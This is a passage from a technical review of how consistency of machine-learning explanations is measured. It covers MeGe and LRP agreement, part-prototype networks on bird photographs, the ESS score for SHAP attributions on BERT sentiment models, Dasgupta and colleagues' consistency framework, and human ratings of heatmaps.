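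They used LRP, which always gives the same explanation for the same model and text, so any variation had to come from differences between the models. To measure agreement, they correlated each model's explanation with the average explanation of all the others:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\operatorname{corr}\Big(\phi_i,\;\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\phi_j\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of models, $\phi_i$ is the attribution from model $i$, and corr is Pearson's correlation, which uses the values, not just their order. A score of 1 means that every model's attribution highlights the same words and gives them the same relative importance.

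In the first task, which was artificial, the models sorted ten-word sentences into two classes that differed in only one word, "John" or "James". All 100 models that the researchers kept were perfectly accurate, and their explanations were almost identical, with high numbers only for the name. When the researchers shuffled the words in every sentence, agreement fell only slightly, but the difference was significant for nearly all of the 80 texts they compared.

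In a second version, they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the presence or absence of "John" determined the class. Accuracy could still be perfect, but for sentences without "John", the agreement between explanations dropped to about 0.7. LRP can assign importance only to words that are present, and the evidence in these sentences was the absence of "John". The models were equally accurate and had presumably learned the same simple rule, but their explanations differed because LRP could not express that rule.

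A score of 0.7 also overstates how closely the models agree with each other. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual models, so a model agrees more closely with the average than with any other single model. If the models' explanations differ from a shared pattern only by independent noise, a correlation of 0.7 with the average corresponds to only about 0.5 between two models. Some of this agreement had little to do with evidence, because the words with the highest average importance tended to be at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

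The researchers then compared two real tasks. The models distinguished astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts with 99.8% accuracy, and news reports from opinion pieces in the French-language press with about 96% accuracy. Agreement differed more between these two tasks than between classes or between normal and shuffled sentences. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary of the abstracts is more distinctive, while telling news from opinion depends more on how words relate to one another. The texts also differed in length and language, so the cause remains uncertain.

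These results strengthen the objection to reading MeGe as a score for explanation methods. The models agreed almost perfectly when one word revealed the answer, and less when they had to recognise that the word was absent. A MeGe score may also depend heavily on how many useful clues the images contain, so a score of 0.7 on satellite images and 0.5 on photographs of animals wouldn't mean that the method works better on satellite images. However, Loncour and colleagues tested only one explanation method and say it is still unclear how this kind of variation relates to faithfulness.

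They also suggest studying the range of explanations that equally good models produce, instead of the explanation from a single one. In an earlier paper, *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025), Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert conclude that no single measure captures this kind of variation perfectly. They recommend using the correlation to compare many settings. To examine a particular setting, they recommend box plots, which show how widely each word's importance varies. A user would then see, for example, that "John" is important in every model while the importance of the other words varies. The extra information may make the explanation harder to understand.

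Random seeds also make MeGe harder to interpret. Fel's thesis assumes a deterministic training algorithm, which always produces the same model from the same data. Neural network training meets this assumption only if the developer fixes every random choice. Otherwise, the distance between two explanations reflects both the change in data and the change in random choices. An evaluator could estimate the effect of the random choices by retraining on the same folds with different seeds. If the average distance were 0.20 with different folds and 0.15 with different seeds alone, most of the instability would come from the random choices rather than the change in training photographs.

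## Bird-part prototypes: does a prototype mark the same part in every image?

MeGe tests same-class consistency only indirectly. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) measures it directly with CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. People have marked 15 kinds of body part in these photographs, each with a single point, so a program can look up which part a prototype has matched, wherever that part appears.

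### How ProtoPNet recognises a bird

*This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares regions of a photograph with prototypes of object parts. It usually has ten prototypes for each species and classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network, called the backbone, turns the photograph into a grid of cells, for example 7 × 7, and describes each cell with a list of numbers.
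2. ProtoPNet compares every prototype, which is a list of the same length, with every cell.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the similarity of the best-matching cell.
4. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

The similarity between a cell $z$ and a prototype $p$ is

$$\log\frac{\|z-p\|^2+1}{\|z-p\|^2+\epsilon}$$

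where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the similarity is 9.2 if the two lists are identical, 2.4 if their squared distance is 0.1, and 0.7 if it is 1.

During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the most similar cell from the training photographs of its species. A user can then see the prototype as a patch of a real photograph, next to a heatmap of the region it matched in the new photograph, and the explanation is that the region looks like the patch.

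Suppose a prototype's patch shows a cardinal's crest, but the prototype matches the crest in one photograph and the belly in the next. Both matches raise the score for "cardinal", so the explanation correctly describes how ProtoPNet calculated the score. But a user who reads the second match as "this looks like a crest" is misled, and can't work out what the prototype stands for. Training doesn't prevent this, because two regions can have similar lists of numbers without looking alike to a person.

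### Counting the parts in a box

To find the part that a prototype has matched, Huang and colleagues enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph. They draw a box of 72 × 72 pixels around the strongest match and record which marked parts lie inside it. They repeat this for every test photograph of the prototype's species. The share of photographs in which prototype $j$ has part $i$ in its box is

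$$a_{ji}=\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}o_{ji}(x)$$

where $I_j$ is the set of test photographs and $o_{ji}(x)$ is 1 if the part is in the box and 0 if it isn't. A prototype is consistent if at least one part has a share of 0.8 or more. The consistency score of a network is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent.

Here is an example with 30 test photographs and two prototypes:

| Part in the box | Prototype A | Prototype B |
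|---|---|---|
| Beak | 25 of 30 (0.83) | 23 of 30 (0.77) |
| Throat | 18 of 30 (0.60) | 17 of 30 (0.57) |
| Belly | 3 of 30 (0.10) | 5 of 30 (0.17) |

Prototype A passes because of the beak, and prototype B fails, so a network with only these two prototypes would score 50%. The shares can add up to more than 1 because a box can contain several parts.

One of the real prototypes for the yellow-billed cuckoo marked the head almost every time, and its highest share was 0.97. Another moved between the wing, belly and feet, and its highest share was far below 0.8.

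The stability score tests the input stability of prototypes. Huang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each photograph and draw the box again. The score is the percentage of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts as before, averaged over all prototypes. If noise changes which parts are in a prototype's box in 6 of 30 photographs, that prototype scores 80%.

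Under this definition, even a prototype that always matches the sky counts as perfectly stable, because its box contains no parts before or after the noise is added. A box that moves by a few pixels and loses the throat counts as changed, even if it still contains the beak and eye.

### Results and the changes that raised the score

Most of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the consistency test. The table shows consistency scores, in percent, for five backbones. TesNet is a successor to ProtoPNet that gives each species its own region of the space where the network compares cells and prototypes. The last three columns show successive stages of Huang and colleagues' own model.

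| Backbone | ProtoPNet | TesNet | Revised ProtoPNet | With score aggregation | With feature alignment as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 15.1 | 53.3 | 52.9 | 67.5 | 70.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 28.3 | 48.6 | 50.7 | 59.2 | 62.1 |
| VGG-19 | 31.6 | 46.8 | 44.6 | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.9 | 63.1 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 68.1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 21.2 | 62.2 | 56.3 | 70.0 | 72.0 |

Stability varied less, from 53.8 to 60.4 for ProtoPNet and from 63.5 to 72.1 for the final model. Even at the highest score, noise changed which parts were in the box more than a quarter of the time.

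Score aggregation addresses a conflict between species. The wings of a chipping sparrow and a field sparrow look almost the same. In ProtoPNet, a prototype for the chipping sparrow's wing should match the first bird but not the second, because a match counts against every other species. Training therefore pushes the prototype away from the wing. Huang and colleagues let each prototype count only towards its own species:

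$$\text{score}_k=\sum_{j\in P_k}w_j\,g_j(x)$$

Here $P_k$ is the set of prototypes for species $k$, $g_j(x)$ is the strongest similarity for prototype $j$, and the weights $w_j$ are positive and sum to 1. After this change, prototypes for different species could represent similar parts. On ResNet-34, the average number of close counterparts a prototype had in other species rose from 3.9 to 8.5.

Feature alignment addresses location. The early layers of a network keep track of where things are in the photograph, but the deep layers, which ProtoPNet uses for matching, can lose this information. The training penalty is

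$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\max\left(\left|t^{\text{deep}}_{ij}-t^{\text{early}}_{ij}\right|-0.1,\;0\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of cells and $t_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between cells $i$ and $j$ in the given layer. If two regions look different to an early layer, they should also look different to the deep one.

On every backbone, these two changes account for less than half of the improvement in consistency over ProtoPNet. On ResNet-34, for example, the revised ProtoPNet gained 37.8 points before the two changes added another 17.7. The revision uses a different similarity function, a penalty that keeps a species' prototypes apart, and different training settings. Huang and colleagues don't report how much each of these contributed to consistency in their main results.

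The final model may also have lost the exact link between its prototypes and the training photographs, which the score doesn't measure. According to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023), the model skips the step that replaces each prototype with a cell from a training photograph. A user can still look at the most similar training patch, but that patch only approximates the prototype.

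### Is a consistent network more accurate?

Huang and colleagues report that consistency and accuracy rise together. Among networks with the same backbone, the more accurate ones generally had higher consistency scores. ProtoPNet classified species more accurately when their prototypes were more consistent, and its consistency score rose during training. The researchers argue that a network that compares the head in a new photograph with the belly in a training photograph will make mistakes.

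A causal link between prototype consistency and accuracy is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. If a species has a distinctive head and photographers usually capture it from the side, it could have both consistent prototypes and high accuracy without one causing the other. Training also improves many things at once, so two of them rising together is weak evidence that one causes the other.

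Some of Huang and colleagues' results also do not fit the pattern. ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, scored 71.2% for accuracy and 16.4 for consistency with a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, its accuracy was 82.2% but its consistency was still 16.4. Combining five such trees raised accuracy to 87.2% but consistency only to 16.8. ProtoPNet was most consistent on the two backbones where it was least accurate, although its accuracy varied by only about two points.

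Accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring consistency, because consistency can change while accuracy stays nearly the same. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype network with fixed prototypes that compete for each region of the photograph. Removing this competition, along with the rule that only the strongest match counts, lowered accuracy only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

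### Problems with the box and the threshold

In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, the box covers about a tenth of the area, which is often enough to include several parts of a small bird's head. A prototype could match the beak in 15 photographs and the back of the neck in another 15, and still have the eye in its box in all 30. The prototype would count as consistent because of the eye, which it never matched.

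The score can also reject a good prototype. If a bird's legs are visible in only 23 of 30 photographs, a prototype that marks them whenever they are visible has a share of 0.77 and fails. Every photograph has a strongest match, even if it is very weak, so in the other seven the match lands on something other than the legs. Carmichael and colleagues avoid this by counting only the photographs in which the part is visible, so the same prototype gets a share of 1.

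The threshold also discards information. A prototype with 24 hits gets the same credit as one with 30, while one with 23 gets none. With so few photographs, chance affects which prototypes pass. If each photograph is an independent trial, a prototype with a long-run hit rate of 75% has about a 35% chance of passing with 30 photographs, and one with a rate of 85% has about a 15% chance of failing.

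*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses purity, a score with no threshold. Purity is the percentage of a prototype's patches that show its most frequent part. If the evaluator uses all 30 boxes in the example above, prototype A gets 83% and prototype B gets 77%, which reflects how similar they are. The score also depends on which patches are included. The original evaluation of PIP-Net, another prototype network, used only the ten training photographs that matched each prototype best, where the prototype is probably most reliable.

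All of these scores require someone to mark the parts first, which limits both what counts as consistent and, in most evaluations, the subject to birds. A prototype that matched the water behind a duck in every photograph would fail, because nobody marked the water. The score therefore measures both whether the evidence stays the same and whether it is part of the bird. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images with precise part labels, though the results may not carry over to photographs.

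The score also doesn't measure whether prototypes duplicate one another, so all ten prototypes for a species could mark the head and pass. *Diverse by Design* (2026) shows a ProtoPNet example in which five prototypes marked the background and two marked the wing, and it measures the coverage and diversity of the prototypes separately.

### Which pixels produced the match?

More fundamentally, the box may be in the wrong place. Enlarging the grid places the box correctly only if each cell describes the part of the photograph at the same position. Carmichael and colleagues point out that a network could swap the rows and columns of its grid, which would move the box without changing the similarities.

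Even a cell in the right position can depend on far more than the pixels under it. The region of a photograph that can influence a cell is its receptive field, and in most backbones used for ProtoPNet, the average receptive field is the whole photograph. A cell over the beak may therefore match a prototype partly because of the tail or a branch.

Carmichael and colleagues' remedy, PixPNet, uses backbones with smaller receptive fields and marks the region that can influence each cell. They tested its heatmaps by starting from random pixels and restoring the real ones in order of importance, as in insertion tests of faithfulness. For a network based on VGG-13, their heatmaps recovered the original similarity after 13% of the pixels were restored, compared with 84% for enlarged grids.

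Their method of locating matches also changed the consistency scores, even though the networks stayed the same:

| Backbone | Average receptive field | Consistency, enlarged grid | Consistency, receptive fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, shallower version | 9.7% | 48.1 | 66.9 |
| VGG-16, deeper version | 52.5% | 44.1 | 69.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.8% | 53.5 | 47.9 |

The consistency score thus depends on both the network and the method used to locate its matches. A high score also doesn't guarantee small, well-defined evidence, because each match in the high-scoring VGG-16 network could depend on about half of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues kept the 72-pixel box so that others could compare their scores, and they acknowledge that it doesn't fit every network. Limiting the receptive field also reduces accuracy, and the VGG-13 network was only 75.3% accurate.

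Drawing the evidence differently can also change other test results. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024), ProtoPNet's score on a test that deletes single parts rose from 0.24 to 0.73 when similarity maps replaced boxes.

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, object that a heatmap can highlight many cells even though only the strongest match affects the prediction. They split an ordinary trained classifier's weights for each species into three prototypes. Their model averages the matches over all cells, so every highlighted region affects the prediction and the prototypes' contributions add up to the original score. Its consistency ranged from 49.7 to 65.2 on the five backbones. It scored higher than the revised ProtoPNet on every backbone, but lower than the full model from Huang and colleagues, which Tan and colleagues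 left out of their comparison.

### QuanProto and current scores

Researchers still use the two scores. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) includes them in what it calls the established evaluation protocol, although the survey *This looks like what?* (2025) lists the lack of standardised evaluation as an open problem in the field.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) is the broadest evaluation so far. It tests ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, using QuanProto, a software library with 22 metrics. The metrics cover heatmap accuracy, stability under small changes, differences between prototypes, overlap with the bird and its parts, and explanation size.

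PIP-Net did best on most of them. It trains on two altered versions of each photograph and learns to assign matching regions to the same prototype. Its prototypes changed least when Schlinge and colleagues altered brightness, colour and sharpness and added noise. But consistency was low for all three networks, and only slightly better for PIP-Net. Prototypes often seemed to have a clear meaning in one photograph but a different meaning in another.

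The low consistency scores are hard to interpret because QuanProto uses a different formula. It has no threshold and averages the shares over all parts:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}a_{ji}$$

where $C$ is the number of parts. If $a_{ji}$ is again the share of photographs with part $i$ in the box, a prototype that marks only the beak in every photograph scores 1/15, or 0.07. One that marks only the beak in half of the photographs and only the tail in the other half gets the same score. A box that always contains five parts scores 0.33. As printed, the formula rewards large boxes and can't tell a consistent prototype from an inconsistent one. The comparisons of individual photographs are better evidence here.

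Schlinge and colleagues also trained the networks under different conditions from those in the original papers. To make the networks comparable, they gave PIP-Net a 7 × 7 grid instead of 28 × 28, and accuracy on birds and cars was generally 5 to 10 points below the original results. *ProtoMask* (2025), which used similar metrics, also found that prototypes covered several parts. Its own network, which relies on automatically segmenting the photograph, had the lowest consistency because the segments varied within a class.

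QuanProto also measures how many prototypes respond to an image, which the consistency score does not. On the bird photographs, an average of 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes had a similarity of more than a tenth of the highest one, compared with 68 for PIP-Net. An explanation that shows only the top few prototypes can therefore leave out much of the evidence, even if each of them is consistent. *Tell me why* likewise finds that the displayed prototypes often account for less than half of the prediction.

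Carretero and colleagues also compared the consistency and stability scores of seven models, including OPAL. The table adds ResNet-152 results for three models that they left out. ProtoPShare is a version of ProtoPNet that merges similar prototypes.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | In the 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, full model | 62.1 | 70.8 | No |
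| Tan and colleagues | 60.0 | 76.0 | No |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 | Yes |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 | Yes |
| TesNet | 48.6 | 60.0 | No |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 | Yes |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 | Yes |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 | Yes |
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 | Yes |

Carretero and colleagues rank OPAL second on both scores, but it is fourth on consistency and third on stability when the missing models are included. The comparison also mixes backbones. The figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool are identical to the ResNet-152 results from Huang and colleagues, while OPAL's accuracy suggests it ran on ConvNeXt, a newer network. TesNet's consistency ranges from 46.8 to 63.1 depending on the backbone, so differences of a few points mean little.

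LucidPPN is the only model in the table that used part information in training. Another network, PDiscoNet, supplied masks that divide each bird into parts, and LucidPPN learned to align its prototypes with them. This probably helps explain its high consistency. A developer may reasonably use such guidance to get prototypes that follow anatomy, but the score doesn't show whether a network would find consistent parts without it. OPAL used no part information, though Carretero and colleagues cropped the photographs around each bird.

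Parts can also be consistent without following the anatomical marks closely. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), the paper's own model produced parts that were more consistent and stable across photographs than PDiscoFormer's, though PDiscoFormer matched the marked bird parts slightly better.

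## Comparing explanations of sentences with the same label

A program can check which part of a bird a prototype marks because people have labelled the parts. Parts of sentences rarely have such labels. The Explanation Stability Score (ESS), which appeared in 2026, doesn't need part labels because it compares attributions directly, averaging their similarity over pairs of inputs with the same label. According to DFKI's catalogue of metrics, Honegger had already restricted comparisons to inputs with the same predicted label before ESS appeared.

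### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The developers of ESS used SHAP attributions. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are words and the payoff is the model's score. The attribution of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[s(S\cup\{i\})-s(S)\right]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $s(S)$ is the score when the model sees only the words in $S$. This is the same as adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the score changes when word $i$ arrives.

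Suppose a model's score for "positive" is 0.5 with no words, 0.4 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad" and 0.7 with "not bad". Adding "not" first lowers the score by 0.1, and adding it after "bad" raises the score by 0.6, so its SHAP attribution is the average, 0.25. The attribution of "bad" is the average of −0.4 and 0.3, or −0.05. The two attributions add up to 0.20. Exact SHAP attributions always add up to the difference between the full score and the score with no words, which here is 0.7 − 0.5.

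A 20-word sentence has over a million subsets of words, so SHAP software usually estimates the attributions from a sample. The ESS experiments allowed 100 model evaluations per input, and inputs could have up to 128 tokens. For the longest inputs, 100 evaluations are too few to estimate every attribution accurately, so some of the difference between two explanations may be sampling error.

### The score and its results

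For $m$ inputs with the same label, ESS is

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\left(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\right)$$

The developers trained the language models BERT, its relative RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT to tell positive from negative film reviews. They used single sentences from the SST-2 dataset and longer reviews from IMDB. They then replaced each word with a synonym with 20% probability and computed the score again. The table shows the results on test data.

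| Model | Dataset | ESS, original | ESS, with synonyms | Faithfulness, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.003 |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| BERT | IMDB | 0.149 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| RoBERTa | IMDB | 0.189 | 0.170 | 0.002 |
| DistilBERT | IMDB | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

BERT's fall on SST-2 was statistically significant (p = 0.021). Before rounding, DistilBERT's score on SST-2 fell by 23%, compared with 14% for BERT and 10% for RoBERTa. DistilBERT's drop looks small only because its score started close to zero, yet the developers conclude that its explanations were more robust to synonyms than those of the larger models. Less variation from one input to another should raise the score, which contradicts their suggestion that DistilBERT's low score reflects simpler, less varied explanations.

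The faithfulness figures are hard to interpret because the developers describe the measure in two ways: as the correlation between the model's output and the sum of the five largest attributions, and as the drop in the model's confidence when important words are masked. The figures are close to zero, which is a bad sign under either description. The developers suspect that RoBERTa's attributions were badly scaled, but multiplying all attributions by the same number wouldn't change a correlation. Without better evidence of faithfulness, RoBERTa's higher ESS doesn't show that its reasoning is more consistent.

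### Which words to compare

Because cosine similarity compares attributions position by position, the result for two sentences depends on how the program lines up their words.

Suppose the attributions for "great film" are 0.8 and 0.1, and those for "a truly great film" are 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the program fills the shorter list with zeros and matches the attributions by position, it compares (0.8, 0.1, 0, 0) with (0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The cosine similarity is only 0.015, although "great" has the highest attribution in both sentences. If the program matches the attributions by word, the similarity is 0.99.

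Comparing by position can also make different evidence look the same. "A moving film" and "a funny film" could both have the attributions (0, 0.8, 0.1), which gives a similarity of 1.

Some explanation methods also favour certain positions regardless of the evidence. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. They recorded which position had the highest attribution in each sequence and measured how unevenly these positions were spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of SHAP scored between 0.10 and 0.26, and plain gradients scored as high as 0.66. When BERT learned a real task, recognising causal statements, its attributions slightly favoured the last of three sentences, even though the sentences appeared in every possible order. This kind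 of bias could raise a position-by-position score without any shared evidence.

Matching by word avoids this problem but treats "great" and "superb" as unrelated. *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) partly solves this for ranked lists of words by multiplying the penalty for a mismatch by one minus the two words' similarity in meaning. If "great" and "superb" have a similarity of 0.9, the mismatch counts for only a tenth as much. This requires a reliable measure of similarity in meaning. If the measure rates "good" and "bad" as similar because they appear in similar sentences, it would hide the difference that matters most here.

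Photographs pose the same problem. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) flips or rotates a photograph, computes a new heatmap, and undoes the flip or rotation on that heatmap before comparing it with the original one. The pixels then line up because both heatmaps show the same scene. No such operation turns one panda photograph into another, or one review into another. MeGe avoids the problem by explaining the same image with several models.

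### Classes with many kinds of evidence

Even with perfect matching, it isn't clear that ESS should be high. Reviewers praise films for their acting, story, humour or music, and a good model should use whichever of these a review mentions. If a class has $k$ equally common kinds of evidence, and explanations have a similarity of 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds, the average similarity over many inputs is about $1/k$. A model that relied on the word "film" in every review would score 1, while a model that correctly used ten kinds of evidence would score about 0.10, close to BERT's 0.110 on SST-2.

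ESS uses only same-label pairs, but pairs with different labels would provide a useful comparison. If same-label pairs had an average similarity of 0.11 and different-label pairs 0.10, the attributions would have little in common that is specific to a class. The same ESS of 0.11 would be more informative if different-label pairs averaged 0.01. The evaluator would have to explain the same output for every review, such as the score for "positive", so that a change of sign doesn't create the difference.

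### Same explanation, same prediction

In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) reverse the requirement. They test whether inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction, rather than whether inputs of one class get the same explanation. This allows a class to have many kinds of evidence. If a model predicts "savannah" for one photograph with the explanation "contains a zebra", it should predict "savannah" for other photographs with that explanation, but it can also predict "savannah" for a photograph with the explanation "contains a baobab tree".

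They define two measures. If $f(x)$ is the prediction for an input $x$ and $e(x)$ is the explanation, then

$$\text{consistency}(x)=\Pr\left[f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\right]$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(x)=\Pr\left[f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ is true of }x'\right]$$

where $x'$ is another input drawn from the same data. Sufficiency also counts photographs that contain a zebra but have a different explanation. Despite the name, this is not the sufficiency measure for rationales. The overall scores are averages over all inputs.

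To estimate either measure from $n$ inputs, Dasgupta and colleagues use

$$\hat M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[N_i>1]\,\frac{N_i^{\text{same}}-1}{N_i-1}$$

For consistency, $N_i$ is the number of inputs with the same explanation as input $i$. For sufficiency, it is the number of inputs for which input $i$'s explanation is true. $N_i^{\text{same}}$ is the number of these inputs that also have the same prediction as input $i$. Subtracting 1 excludes input $i$ itself. If there is no other input to compare with, input $i$ counts as zero.

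Here is an example with six reviews, each explained by a single highlighted word:

| Review contains | Highlighted word | Prediction | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great, superb | great | positive | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| great | great | positive | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| great | great | negative | 0 | 1/3 |
| dull | dull | negative | 1 | 1 |
| dull, great | dull | negative | 1 | 1 |
| superb | superb | positive | 0 | 1 |

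The averages are 0.50 for consistency and 0.67 for sufficiency. The last review gets no credit for consistency because no other review has "superb" as its explanation. But it gets credit for sufficiency because the first review also contains the word and has the same prediction.

Dasgupta and colleagues tried both measures on a simple linear model that classified film reviews. They compared four ways of highlighting words. One, "top coefficient", highlights the word with the largest weight in the model. Another, Anchors, searches for a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction.

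| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The paper describes uniqueness as the share of reviews whose explanation is unique. But these reviews count as zero in the consistency score, so if half the reviews had unique explanations, as the reported 0.50 would mean, the consistency of "top coefficient" could not exceed 0.50. The uniqueness column probably shows the number of distinct explanations divided by the number of reviews.

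The last row shows the main limitation of the estimator. An explanation that highlights the whole review has perfect consistency by definition, but it never recurs, so the estimate is zero. Changing the formula wouldn't fix this, because Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish a perfect explanation method from one with a consistency of 0.5. Even when explanations do recur, the sample must be large enough to include them more than once. Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as both model and explanation, so the true score was 1. For a tree with 2,048 possible explanations, the estimate needed 4,300 inputs to reach 0.9.

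SHAP has the same problem because its attributions almost never repeat in practice. Its exact attributions add up to the model's score minus a constant, so two inputs with identical attributions must have the same score and prediction, and consistency is perfect in theory. On census records used to predict income, however, the estimated consistency was 0.02. Rounding the attributions to two digits raised it to 0.11, and rounding to one digit raised it to 0.95. The best way to group explanations varied between datasets. On chess positions, rounding to one digit left the estimate at 0, while using only the signs of the top five attributions gave 0.35.

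By default, the software toolkit Quantus groups attributions by the signs of the top few features. Its documentation marks lower scores as better, which contradicts the definition, so a user who relies on the documentation would rank methods in reverse order.

Coarse grouping can give poor explanations a high consistency score. If a model gives the same prediction for 90% of inputs, a method that always gives the same explanation has a consistency of $0.9^2+0.1^2$, or 0.82. The score also depends on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records into two populations with different shares of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent method in one and SHAP in the other.

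ESS and this framework can give very different results. A model that recognises pandas by their eyes, by bamboo or by snow has low same-class consistency, but it scores well on Dasgupta and colleagues' measure if each of these always leads to "panda". A method that highlights "film" in every review has perfect same-class consistency if the program matches by word. But the same explanation accompanies both positive and negative predictions, so its consistency in the framework is only about 0.5 when the two are equally common.

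### Explaining a prediction by a similar example

Some methods explain a prediction by showing a similar training example. If a model classifies a photograph as a cat, the explanation might be another photograph of a cat. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposes an identical class test for such methods: the training example that a method ranks as most relevant should belong to the class that the model predicted. A method fails this test if it explains a prediction of "cat" with a photograph of a dog.

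They also propose an identical *subclass* test, which addresses classes with several kinds of evidence. They randomly merge a dataset's classes into two new ones, one of which might contain cats, frogs and trucks. After training a model on the new classes, they check whether the example given to explain a prediction about a cat is another cat. A frog would have the same label, but it would be a poor reason for the prediction.

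Hanawa and colleagues ran both tests on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test inputs. The table shows the average success rates of five ways to choose the most relevant example.

| How the method chooses the example | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine similarity of the last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
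| Cosine similarity of the raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Fisher kernel | 0.226 | 0.180 |

The gradients show how each training example would change the model's weights. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test input would change if a training example were left out. They did badly because a few training examples with very large gradients repeatedly ranked highest, whatever the class of the test input. The Fisher kernel had the same problem. Cosine similarity avoids it by ignoring the length of the gradients.

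But the near-perfect result for gradients is partly built in, because each gradient depends on the example's label. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that the similarity is

$$\cos(r,r')\cos(x,x')$$

where $r$ is the model's predicted probabilities minus the label, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the first factor is exactly 1 for examples with the same label and −1 for examples with different labels. If all the input values are positive, as pixel values can be, the second factor is positive too. The most relevant example then always has the right class, even if the model has learned nothing useful. The subclass test is more informative because the labels don't reveal the subclass, and the first factor alone did no better than chance on it.

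Hanawa and colleagues present both tests as minimum requirements for plausibility, not faithfulness. An example of the right class makes a sensible explanation even if it didn't influence the model.

### Asking people whether heatmaps agree

People can often tell whether two heatmaps mark the same part of a bird, even if the bird has moved. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed participants five correctly classified photographs of one species, each with its heatmap. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the heatmaps focused on the same or similar parts. The heatmaps all explained the same kind of network, which was 73% accurate on the CUB-200-2011 bird photographs. Each survey had 24 questions and about 20 to 25 respondents, who knew machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods.

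FullGrad, which combines gradients from several layers of the network, had the highest average rating, at 4.51. Most other methods scored between 3.7 and 3.9, and Grad-CAM scored lowest, at 3.22. All the methods explained the same network, so these differences come largely from the methods themselves. A heatmap that covers the whole bird might also get a high rating, because it marks the same parts every time. Counting the labelled parts that each heatmap covers, as in the tests of prototypes, could detect such heatmaps.

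Another experiment in the study gives a reason to doubt FullGrad's high rating. Participants saw a photograph of an animal with four heatmaps, one for each of the network's four highest-scoring classes, and were asked to pick the heatmap for the correct class. They chose correctly 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM but only 23.7% with FullGrad, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. FullGrad's heatmaps may look alike within a class partly because they look alike for every class. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments used different photographs and separately trained networks. Showing participants heatmaps from different bird species as well would test it directly.

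## Consistent evidence that is irrelevant to the class: known shortcuts as tests

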